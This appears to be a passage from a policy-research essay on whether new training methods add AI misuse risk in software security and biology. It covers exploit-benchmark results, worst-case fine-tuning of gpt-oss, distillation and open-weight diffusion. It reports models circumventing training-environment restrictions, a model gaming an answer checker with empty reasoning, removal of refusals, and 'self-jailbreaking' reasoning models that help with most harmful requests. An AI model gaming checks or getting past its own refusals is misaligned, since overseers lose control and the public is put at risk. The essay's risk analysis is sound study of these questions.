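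The step from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is the best evidence that gains in general reasoning carry over to vulnerability discovery. If Anthropic's description of its training is accurate, the share of OSS-Fuzz targets the model could crash doubled without any deliberate security training. Exploit development improved even more, from 2 complete exploits on ExploitBench to 99. A large jump in exploit development therefore doesn't require a special explanation, which makes Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview more believable.

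The evidence from Opus 5 is weaker support for conclusions about reasoning methods in general, because the model's largest general gains included agentic coding. A model that learns to find the cause of a bug in a large program is learning a skill very close to vulnerability discovery. The evidence doesn't show that a similar gain from mathematics training would have the same effect.

Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 gives a rough test of residuals. On Anthropic's internal version of the capability index, Opus 5 scores 162.1 and Mythos 5 scores 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. When two models have the same general score, the line predicts the same security score for both, so any gap between their actual security scores is a gap between their residuals, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$.

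Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are nearly equal at discovering vulnerabilities, but Mythos 5 is much better at developing exploits. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 got at least partway in 218 of 250 attempts and finished 131 of those (60%), while Mythos 5 got at least partway in 225 and finished 221 (98%).

Anthropic concludes from both tests that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. The Firefox result adds little support for this, since the model receives the crashes at the start. Even the OSS-Fuzz result may overstate how close Opus 5 is to Mythos 5. Anthropic chose starting points where crashes were already known, and both models reach about 80%, which may be near the highest score the test allows.

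The gap in exploit development also varies by test. It is 36 percentage points on Firefox. On ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for partial progress, Mythos 5 averages 10.80 and Opus 5 averages 10.14 when the test software encourages the model to keep trying. The complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz, 13 and 4, are so few that luck could explain part of the difference.

The general scores are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of 158.0 to 167.3 for Opus 5 and 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 were really three points ahead, and each point added ten percentage points on the Firefox test, general capability would account for 30 of the 36 percentage points between the models. But a hidden general lead should also make Mythos 5 better at finding flaws, and it is barely better on the OSS-Fuzz test, though that test may be too easy to show the difference.

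The most likely conclusion is that the two models differ in exploit development by more than their general capability explains. That still leaves several possible causes:

- Mythos 5 may have had security training that Opus 5 did not.
- The models may differ in size or pre-training in ways that matter more for long, difficult exploits than for the benchmarks in the general index.
- Anthropic may have held the Opus models back. The technology news site ITPro quotes the company as saying that it experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" security capabilities while training Opus 4.7. If it did something similar with later models, part of the gap is a negative residual for Opus 5.
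- A model can get security practice that nobody planned. In reinforcement learning, a model that gets around a restriction in its training environment and completes the task may collect the reward anyway.

Unplanned practice blurs the line between general and direct training, and a developer could truthfully describe it as something "we did not deliberately train". It is probably not the main reason for this gap, because Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 try to circumvent restrictions about equally often when Anthropic's staff use them, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. But behaviour in use is only a rough guide to what happened in training.

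The attempt to reduce security skill separately matters for the wider question, whether or not it worked. If developers can lower exploit skill while general capability rises, then a training method can affect risk independently of general capability, and can even reduce it. Anyone who assumes that risk simply follows capability would not look for such an effect.

For an ordinary reasoning method, then, "only the risk of general progress" is a more reasonable guess about vulnerability discovery than about exploit development.

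### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could settle this directly by training copies of one base model with two different methods until both show the same gain in general capability, then giving them the same security tests. Any consistent difference in the security scores must come from the methods or the training data, because everything else is the same. The comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 resembles this experiment, but Anthropic built those models as products, and they may differ in many other ways.

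Matching the general gain is the hard part. If one copy of the model is trained on mathematics and another on code, a general score based mostly on mathematics will overstate the first copy's general gain. The researchers would then stop its training too early and underestimate the method's effect on security. They should match the copies on a broad set of benchmarks that excludes the training subjects. A third copy that reaches the same general score through longer pre-training would also help, because the definition of distinct risk is based on that comparison.

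Researchers should run each training method on each dataset to separate the effects of method and data. Otherwise, they might attribute an effect to a reinforcement learning algorithm when it came from the programming problems.

The security tests should measure discovery and exploit development separately, with the same budget for every model. The base model must be strong enough to score above zero. Even Claude Sonnet 5, a capable commercial model, produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench. Partial credit makes the test more sensitive, and with it Sonnet 5 averaged 4.18 points out of 16.

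A credible result needs a lot of repetition. With 250 attempts per model and success rates near 50%, two models will often differ by several percentage points by chance, and only a gap of about nine points or more would be statistically significant. Repeated attempts at the same flaw are not independent, so the real threshold is higher. Training results also vary by chance, so each method needs several training runs. This repetition is expensive for a university group, but a large developer already has the models, the tests and the computing power.

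A developer could also provide evidence without new training by publishing general and security scores for versions of a model saved at different stages of training. For Mythos Preview, outsiders would need only a general score for the early version to check whether security skill grew faster than general capability between that version and the final one.

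## What happens when a general training method is aimed at security tasks

Anthropic says it avoided training Claude Opus 5 on security tasks. Someone who wants a model for attacking software has no reason to avoid such training, and can apply a published training method to security problems instead of mathematics problems.

How much a new method adds in such hands depends mainly on whether a program can check success in the field, which RLVR requires, and whether training data is scarce. A data-efficient method removes an obstacle only where a lack of data was holding people back. Security and biology differ on both properties, and OpenAI has tested direct use in each field. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of it to be as capable as possible in the two fields. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins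 and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

### What a program can check

The results of many security tasks are easy to check. In a hacking-competition challenge, the contestant usually has to recover a secret string, so checking an answer takes one comparison. A program can also detect a crash or confirm that patched software still passes its tests. It is harder to score automatically how serious a flaw is or whether an intruder would have escaped notice on a well-defended network.

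In biology, the real test is laboratory work, which is slow and can't be checked by software alone, so developers use written questions instead. For one benchmark, OpenAI had scientists write down procedures they had used in the laboratory, introduce a mistake and describe the failed result. The model has to find the mistake. Software can grade the answers, but a high score doesn't show that a novice with the model's help could do the laboratory work.

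Even a perfect checker is useless if the model never succeeds, because group relative policy optimization needs a mixture of successes and failures. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and makes $n$ independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is about 90% if the model succeeds a quarter of the time, but 8% if it succeeds once in a hundred. RLVR on hard security tasks therefore does little for a weak model and could do much more for one that already succeeds sometimes. General progress makes training directly on security tasks more productive, even if the training method stays the same.

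### Where data is scarce

There is plenty of material for training models on security tasks: open-source software, public databases of known flaws, and many past competition challenges with known answers. RLVR also doesn't need written solutions, because the model produces its own attempts. Realistic practice networks are scarcer because specialists have to build them, and a training method that needs fewer problems doesn't make each network easier to build.

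Biology data takes far more expert time to produce. OpenAI's benchmark of laboratory mistakes contains only 52 procedures, with three questions each. To set the human baseline, 12 scientists with PhDs answered a subset. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology training data probably takes more expertise than a novice has. A method that needed a tenth as many examples would remove much of that work.

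However, the benefit may be smaller than it looks. The s1 results suggest that a few examples mostly draw out what a model can already do. If so, they can't supply facts the model never learned, and Wallace and colleagues point out that many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge of the world than on reasoning. Practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down is also scarce in pre-training data.

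A better RLVR method is therefore more likely to add distinct risk in security. Data efficiency matters more in biology, at least where the model already has the relevant knowledge.

### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated possible harm by measuring how frequently the model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the released version, which anyone who downloads the weights can train further. They therefore trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, as an attacker would.

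The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who can't build a model as strong as gpt-oss from scratch. To estimate the most this attacker could achieve, they used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning techniques. They first reduced refusals of unsafe requests to close to 0% while preserving performance on general benchmarks, then trained separate versions for biology and security.

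They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. For example, a High model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The biology version had mixed results on OpenAI's four main tests:

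| Biology test | Expert baseline | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% | Better | Worse | No clear difference |
| Little-known practical knowledge | 80% | Worse | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published procedures | 54% | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
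| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Worse | Worse | Significantly better than all three |

The one-point lead over o3 is effectively a tie. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which tests a slightly later version of the model, reports o3 ahead on that benchmark too. On four other tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the trained model's average score was about the same as o3's and 3 to 5 points higher than that of DeepSeek R1 with web access.

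The large gains in biology came mostly from removing refusals and teaching the model to use a web browser. On the long questions about threats, for example, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The specialised biology data seems to have contributed less. The original gpt-oss also beat the three open models on unpublished procedures, so the lead there didn't depend on the extra training.

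The researchers gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, and the other open models might also have improved with it. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was, which strengthens the conclusion that its release added little risk in biology.

Security training achieved even less. On professional-level competition challenges, the security version scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. The security version still scored three percentage points below o3. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks, four of them rated easy, where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. Without hints, every model scored 0%.

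No other approach added more than four percentage points, and distillation from a stronger model brought no improvement. The model could also retry failed challenges, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts in private, but doing so on a live system would risk detection.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, and released it. METR (2025) reviewed the methodology in advance and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considers five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for High. It said it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them.

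This omission makes the verdict hard for outsiders to check. They can see how the model compares with o3 and with experts, but not how much better it would have had to be for OpenAI to reach a different verdict. METR also reviewed the work under a nondisclosure agreement. It was not asked whether releasing the weights was wise, or about better-resourced groups, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights for others to build on.

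### Why security training added so little

Removing refusals and giving the model web access both helped in biology but were of little use in security. The original gpt-oss never refused the security tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing produced information that helped with the task in only 4%.

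The model's main obstacle was weak general skill at long tasks. It wasted time on slow commands, made errors with its tools, underused hints and gave up too early on promising approaches. Its earlier training had already included extensive practice in using tools, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that more training on security problems changed little.

For this model, direct use seems to have added almost no distinct risk in security. But security training may be able to do more than this experiment showed. The researchers acknowledge that they used simple tools and a fairly small set of training data that left out important skills. They had a large computing budget and strong methods, so the obvious change would be better data. A more data-efficient method wouldn't help with skills missing from the data.

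### Stronger open models in 2026

By July 2026, open-weight models had become much better at security without any special training by their testers. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

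The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GLM-5.2's average run kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. OpenAI used different networks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the newer model can clearly sustain a fairly long attack.

OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss was close to other open models in 2025 therefore can't be used to judge a release in 2026. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem and warned that a series of releases, each adding only a little to what is already available, could eventually make highly dangerous capabilities public. They recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk.

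It is less clear whether security training would still add so little to a stronger model. It might help more, because RLVR could reinforce the model's occasional successes. Or it might help less, because a model that is already good at general programming may have most of the skills that security training would teach. AISI can't tell from its results whether models stall because they lack security skill or because they can't sustain a long plan. If they lack security skill, targeted training should help.

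AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results are not worst-case estimates. The results also don't show that open models will soon match the jump in exploit development seen in Claude Mythos Preview. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed most like Opus 4.6, which was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits.

The worst-case risk from gpt-oss itself can also increase, because its weights are still available and anyone can apply a training method published after August 2025 to them. OpenAI's estimate covers the methods the company had at the time.

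### A small model for defenders

Training aimed at security can also serve defense. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model that Foundation AI, a group at Cisco, built for security analysts.

The group started with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that it had already trained further on 8 billion tokens (pieces of text) about security. It then trained the model on about two million worked examples generated with a Google Gemini model. More than a quarter of the examples concerned security, and about a third were mathematics and coding problems. The rest covered following instructions, conversation, science and safety. The final stage used RLVR on a mix of security, mathematics and instruction-following tasks, and the model attempted each problem five times.

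The table gives scores for the model before and after RLVR, with Meta's general-purpose Llama model of the same size for comparison:

| Test | General-purpose Llama | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying known flaws | 53.1% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Classifying recent flaws | 47.3% | 64.4% | 70.4% |
| Identifying attack techniques | 13.2% | 39.4% | 49.1% |
| Multi-step security questions | 33.5% | 44.0% | 41.1% |
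| Broad security knowledge (SecBench) | 74.9% | 72.6% | 72.5% |
| School mathematics | 82.2% | 75.5% | 82.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 47.9% | 33.1% | 43.3% |
| Writing code | 82.3% | 82.3% | 79.9% |
| Following instructions | 86.2% | 71.0% | 83.7% |

The finished model is 22 points better than the general-purpose Llama model at classifying known flaws, but no better at school mathematics and worse at competition mathematics and coding. It also beat GPT-5 at classifying known flaws, by 75.3% to 72.8%. Targeted training can evidently improve a narrow security skill greatly with little change in general capability.

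This is consistent with the gpt-oss result because the tasks are very different. Classifying a flaw means reading a description and choosing the right category, while breaking into a simulated network takes many dependent steps, which gpt-oss lacked the general skills to complete. None of the ten security benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used requires a model to discover a new flaw or build an exploit, so their gains are weak evidence of either ability.

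The RLVR stage improved general performance more than security performance, even though its training data included security problems. Scores on the ten security benchmarks rose by an average of about 1.7 percentage points, and most of that gain came from the first three in the table. Scores on three of the nine general benchmarks rose by 14 to 45 points, apparently because the model had become better at following instructions. Scores on the other six rose by an average of about 6 points.

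The results can't show how much of the security gain came from the security problems, because the mathematics and instruction-following problems may also have helped and there was no run without the security data. There were also no security scores from a different RLVR method, so it is unclear whether the choice of method mattered.

Yang and colleagues also found a weakness in automatic checking. The checker looked only at the answer, so early in training the model learned to give correct answers with empty or nonsensical reasoning. They added a penalty to stop this, since analysts need to follow the model's reasoning before they act on it. An attacker may care only whether an exploit works, so automatic checking could suit some kinds of attack better than it suits defensive analysis.

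### What a method's author can learn

A worst-case test like OpenAI's estimates how dangerous someone could make one model with a certain budget and the methods available at the time. The estimate helps developers decide whether to release the model's weights. Assessing the risk that a training method adds is a different problem, because the same total gain could come from the method, the security data or both.

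Measuring how much risk a new training method adds requires comparing it with an existing method that uses the same security problems and computing budget. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of security tasks before training, 35% after training with the new method, and 32% after training with the existing one. The new method adds three percentage points of risk rather than 15, because an attacker could already have gained the other 12 with the existing method.

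A data-efficient method might reach the same 32% as the existing method with a tenth of the problems. The final scores wouldn't show this advantage, so the author should compare how much data and computation each method needs to reach the same score. A saving in expert-written examples could matter a great deal in biology, but the same percentage saving might change little in security, where problems are easier to find.

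These comparisons have to use security tasks, because a method's advantage in mathematics may not carry over to longer tasks with rarer rewards. The model also has to be strong enough to solve some of the tasks, and even then, results from a small model can mislead. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that removing safeguards increased dangerous capabilities more in larger models. An author who can test only a small model should limit the conclusion to models of about that size.

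Defensive tasks such as classifying known flaws are a safer place to start, and even an 8-billion-parameter model can improve at them measurably. Researchers can use them to test whether a new method makes better use of security data than an existing one. But the results wouldn't rule out a larger effect on exploit development, which is harder to test responsibly, and improvement there would be more worrying.

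## How cheaper training changes who can reach a dangerous capability

The risk from wider access depends on how many groups can afford to train a dangerous model, so security tests can't detect it. A method that makes training cheaper raises that number, but it also changes what the richest developers can do.

### More actors at the old level, leaders at a new one

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. More actors can afford to train a model to a given level of performance (the access effect), and each actor can reach a higher level for the same money (the performance effect). The paper adapts the idea from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied it to training data.

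In the 2023 version, a model's performance $p$ depends on the money $i$ that its developer spends on computation:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Better chips improve $f_h$, the function that converts money into computation, and better training methods improve $f_a$, which converts computation into performance. These improvements can greatly reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

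As an invented example, suppose that a model's score rises ten points for every tenfold increase in spending, and that a dangerous capability appears at a score of 70. A new method then cuts the cost of reaching any score by a factor of ten.

| Budget | Actors with at least this budget | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 4 | 80 | 90 |
| $10 million | 30 | 70 | 80 |
| $1 million | 200 | 60 | 70 |
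| $100,000 | 1,500 | 50 | 60 |

Thirty actors could reach the dangerous level before, and 200 can now. If each actor independently has a 1% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one of the $N$ actors above the threshold is malicious is $1 - 0.99^N$, which rises from 26% to 87%. The 1% is arbitrary, and newcomers may be more or less trustworthy than large companies, but the number of actors matters even if nearly all of them are harmless.

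A small saving would add far fewer actors. A saving of about a quarter, like HIVE's over the earlier selection method, would lower the $10 million threshold to about $7.7 million. If budgets are spread smoothly between the rows of the table, about seven more actors would then meet it.

The richest actors in the example keep their 20-point lead over those with $1 million. Pilz and colleagues find some reassurance in this, because leading developers should reach a dangerous capability first and can use their stronger models to build defenses before others catch up. However, attackers may still have the advantage in some fields, such as biotechnology.

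That reassurance depends on the method helping the leaders too. A method that helps only those behind them widens access without extending the lead that defenders would rely on. The example multiplies everyone's budget by ten, but Tucker and colleagues also consider methods that work like a fixed amount of extra data. A thousand extra examples would greatly improve the results of someone who has a hundred and do almost nothing for someone who has a million. The program-repair training of Rainone and colleagues was similarly uneven, helping their two smaller models and making the largest one worse.

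In the simplest version of the 2023 model, every actor benefits from each improvement, but Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers increasingly keep their own advances private. A university group may therefore publish a method when a large company already uses something as good. The company gains nothing from the paper, so here too the only effect is on access.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026 suggested that open-weight models' lag behind closed models on security tasks had shortened since 2025. This fits the prediction that capabilities spread, but it is weak evidence of how much cheaper training contributed. The developers of the open models may also have spent more, and some may have trained their models on the outputs of closed models.

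### New methods on weights already released

The simplest version of the 2023 model also assumes that actors have only the AI models they train themselves. Someone who downloads an open-weight model starts with the capability its developer paid for and pays only for further training. Each newly published method also works on models released earlier, as with gpt-oss.

Let $K(t)$ be the set of methods that are public at time $t$, and let $u(m,k)$ be the uplift from released model $m$ after someone with a fixed budget trains it with method $k$. The most that this person can get from the model is

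$$U_m(t) = \max_{k \in K(t)} u(m,k)$$

Nobody can recall a released model or erase knowledge of a method, so $U_m$ can rise after release but cannot fall. A developer who judged the release safe had measured only the initial value of $U_m$.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains why this is hard to allow for in advance. A developer can hire a team to play the attacker. If the team is at least as skilled as the likely attackers and can use the same published research, its results give a reasonable upper limit on what those attackers could currently get from the model. But post-training could improve radically, and a developer probably can't assemble a team that stands in for the entire research community.

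Redwood Research suggests forecasting such improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. Repeating the tests works for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can restrict it after a bad result. The developer of an open-weight model could run the same tests but could not withdraw the model if they showed it had become dangerous.

Further training can considerably improve an existing model's ability to build exploits. *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026), an admiring article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the security group MopMonk AI trained DeepSeek V4.1 Flash further for security work and raised its score on the exploit benchmark ExploitGym by nearly 60%, to 24.3%. That implies the original model scored about 15%. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview built exploits from the intended flaw in about 17% of cases, though the two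 results may not count successes in the same way.

This is a much larger gain than OpenAI got from security training on gpt-oss in 2025. The difference supports the idea that such training helps a model more if it already succeeds sometimes. The article doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the data, so it doesn't show that a new method caused the gain.

A new method matters most for the best downloadable models. Improving a model from 2025 adds little risk if a newer downloadable model is better without the improvement. Small models may be an exception, because they are cheap to run in large numbers. Risk can also fall while uplift rises, because a model that is good at exploiting last year's software flaws is less useful once maintainers have fixed them.

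### Whether RLVR teaches or draws out

How much a method can add to a released model depends partly on the dispute over whether RLVR teaches new abilities or makes existing ones reliable. Researchers study this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves a particular problem with probability $p$, its chance of doing so at least once is

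$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 256. If RLVR raises its success rate per attempt to 60%, its chance of succeeding at least once rises by 59 percentage points with one attempt, but by only about 8 with 256. Better evidence of a new ability would be a trained model that succeeds within a few attempts at a task the original model still fails after a thousand.

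*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises a 2025 comparison by Yue and colleagues, which found that standard RLVR often raised a model's success at one attempt without increasing the range of problems it could solve in many attempts. Sometimes the range shrank. A likely reason is that RLVR gets no signal from problems the model never solves. The 2026 paper argues that ordering the training in a curriculum can overcome this limit.

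The unequal testing that Wu and colleagues criticise can change a model's score substantially. One model's reported score on a competition mathematics test was nearly eight points higher than in their standardised run.

*From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) estimates how many attempts the original model needs, $N_{\text{Base}}$, to match $N_{\text{RL}}$ attempts by the trained one:

$$N_{\text{Base}} \approx \alpha N_{\text{RL}}^{\beta}$$

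When $\beta$ is 1, the original model needs $\alpha$ times as many attempts as the trained model, however many the trained model makes. This roughly held on graduate-level science questions and an instruction-following test. On one mathematics benchmark $\beta$ was below 1, so the trained model's advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the original model scored too close to zero for a good comparison. The evidence for "drawing out" is therefore weakest on the hardest problems, which are probably the most relevant to serious misuse.

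*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that RLVR can teach a model new strategies. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe trained a model from scratch on an artificial puzzle, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The model first learned to shorten strings of letters by applying one rule at a time. RLVR then rewarded it for reaching the right final letter, including on some problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the space allowed.

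On the 32 hardest test problems, the original model found no solution in 1,024 attempts at each. After RLVR, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into valid shortcuts. Training Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits had a similar effect.

Another method in the same study, rejection fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate its own successful attempts. With the same problems and answer check, the model improved quickly and then levelled off, because it also copied invalid steps that happened to appear in successful attempts. At least in this puzzle, the training method affected what the model could eventually do, which is how a method could add distinct risk.

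The puzzle result is narrower than it sounds, however, because the original model had seen all the rules and mainly lacked the space to apply them one by one. Whether a shortcut made from known rules counts as a new ability depends partly on how "new ability" is defined.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the two positions look closer still. It argues that RLVR creates new abilities by making the model better at small sub-tasks, which then combine. As with the ten-step exploit described earlier, gains at each step multiply. A model that gets each of ten steps right 20% of the time completes the task about once in ten million attempts. At 80% per step, it succeeds about once in nine. The training only made existing skills more reliable, but no practical amount of sampling would have revealed the ability beforehand.

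If RLVR only brings out abilities a model already has, it makes harmful abilities cheaper to use but doesn't create new ones. Suppose each attempt costs $2 and training raises the success rate from 2% to 80%. The average cost of a success then falls from $100 to $2.50, so training that costs $5,000 pays for itself after about 51 successes. Training would save money for someone planning thousands of attacks, but not for someone who needs a single success.

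This calculation assumes that the attacker can recognise a success, which is easier in security than in biology. A patient attacker can therefore already use a model's latent ability in security, but a novice in biology gains little from fifty conflicting answers without knowing which one is right. Greater reliability could matter more in biology, if a training method can achieve it without easy automatic checks.

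The dispute also affects release decisions. If RLVR only draws out abilities a model already has, a developer can find most of the dangerous ones before release by giving the model very many attempts at each task. If RLVR can add new abilities, or combine weak skills as in the ten-step example, that test will miss some of the abilities other people later get from the weights.

### Copying a stronger model

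Distillation is the strongest case for capabilities being transferred cheaply, because the student model can learn from a teacher model that already has them. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, points out that developers can also target specific skills by choosing which questions to put to the teacher, and how many.

Adversarial distillation has become a security concern. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines it as the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train or reproduce another. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described the most detailed report then available, in which Anthropic attributed over 16 million interactions through more than 24,000 accounts to three Chinese companies.

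OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, presents copying a model through distillation as a safety issue. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, gives the main reason as the risk that a copy can acquire skill at finding software flaws, or at biology research, without the safeguards that made the original refuse dangerous requests. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same argument.

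OpenAI supported its case with an experiment. A teacher from its Astra class of models carried out programming and defensive security tasks. One student learned from summaries of the teacher's reasoning, which is all that OpenAI shows its users, and an otherwise identical student learned from the full reasoning. Both then had a small amount of reinforcement learning. With the largest allowance for reasoning at test time, they scored as follows:

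| Test | Training stage | Student given summaries | Student given full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on the full reasoning scored higher on both tests, even though the teacher's security work had been defensive and ExploitBench tests attack skills. But when the test allowed much less reasoning, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, 18.0% to 13.6%.

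Reinforcement learning made a larger difference than the choice between summaries and full reasoning, adding 12 to 16 points on ExploitBench and 25 to 29 on SEC-bench Pro. Hiding the reasoning therefore removes only part of what someone copying the model could gain, and a better public method for reinforcement learning could make up some of the loss. The reported figures include no student trained without the teacher's material, so we can't tell from them how much distillation contributed in total.

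Companies have a commercial reason to call distillation dangerous, since it helps their competitors. Open-model developers may also depend on it less than the companies suggest. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from the open-model newsletter Interconnects, accepts that distillation helps open models keep up on benchmarks but doubts that it helps substantially. OpenAI's experiment is some evidence against that view in security, though it involved one starting model and used OpenAI's own model as the teacher.

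Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defenses cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. A method that needed a tenth or a hundredth as much data could, in principle, cancel that gain. Fu and colleagues' single-problem result doesn't show that this is possible, because their student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text, which a company hosting a model can withhold. Someone using an open-weight teacher can see these probabilities without going through a hosting company.

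### Defenders, small laboratories and free downloads

Cheaper training also helps people who protect software. Tucker and colleagues use automated vulnerability detection as their example and conclude that the net effect on misuse depends on whether the field favours attack or defence, how quickly defenders adopt new tools, and whether attackers' or defenders' abilities grow faster.

The performance effect already has a large defensive use. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated search of Linux, the operating system on most servers, that confirmed 948 flaws and produced patches for them. The search cost $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,270 per flaw. That is expensive for a volunteer project, so cheaper models would let more maintainers do similar work. However, a patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it, while an attacker can exploit a flaw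 without waiting for others to act.

Cheaper training also means that more small groups can afford to build specialised defensive tools like Cisco's security model. Defenders may also need models they control. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) describes an incident in which safeguards kept closed models from helping to defend against an attack, and an open-weight model helped instead.

Perhaps the best argument for publishing efficient methods is that a low training cost matters little when people can download a capable model for free. In June, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had closed the gap with the leading ones. That was somewhat early, since the AI Security Institute measured a lag in July, but the next generation of open models was much stronger. 日本時事新聞 reports that Japan's AI safety institute found GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight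 model, more than twice as capable as its predecessor at producing attack code.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, treated GLM-5.3 as a test of earlier warnings. In the autumn he argued that the model had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that little had visibly changed, even though its weights had been public for over a month. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been released openly in April. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, which people called "Black October", came after he made this argument.

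Lambert (2026) largely stands by this position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, but admits he is nervous about it. He doubts that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the software industry has to change how it works, at considerable expense. He still expects people to manage, partly because an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page.

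Lambert's caution seems justified. A quiet month or two is weak evidence of safety, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not notice a break-in for months. The disclosures are also ambiguous, since many may come from defenders who found flaws before anyone exploited them.

GLM-5.3 weakens one part of the access argument, because a small group gains little from a method for training a model to that level when it can download one. But the group can also apply the method to GLM-5.3 and get a more capable model than any available for free, at a fraction of the cost of building one from scratch.

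## Whether reasoning training makes models more willing to help with harm

A training method can add misuse risk without making any model more capable or any training run cheaper. Most chat models go through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. If later training on mathematics or code makes a model refuse these requests less often, people can get more harmful help from it, even though the new training data was harmless.

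Several experiments have found that models refuse fewer harmful requests after reasoning training, sometimes far fewer. The effect depends heavily on how the model learns to reason. Models trained to imitate written solutions seem to lose more refusals than models trained with RLVR, though the evidence for RLVR is less reassuring than it first looks.

### Self-jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model past its own refusals, and users normally supply it. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) describes models that get past their refusals on their own. Yong and Bach tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, built on Qwen, Llama and Phi models and trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics, code and science. They gave each model 313 plainly harmful requests without trying to trick it. The original models helped with fewer than 5% of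 the requests, while the reasoning versions helped with 60 to 95%.

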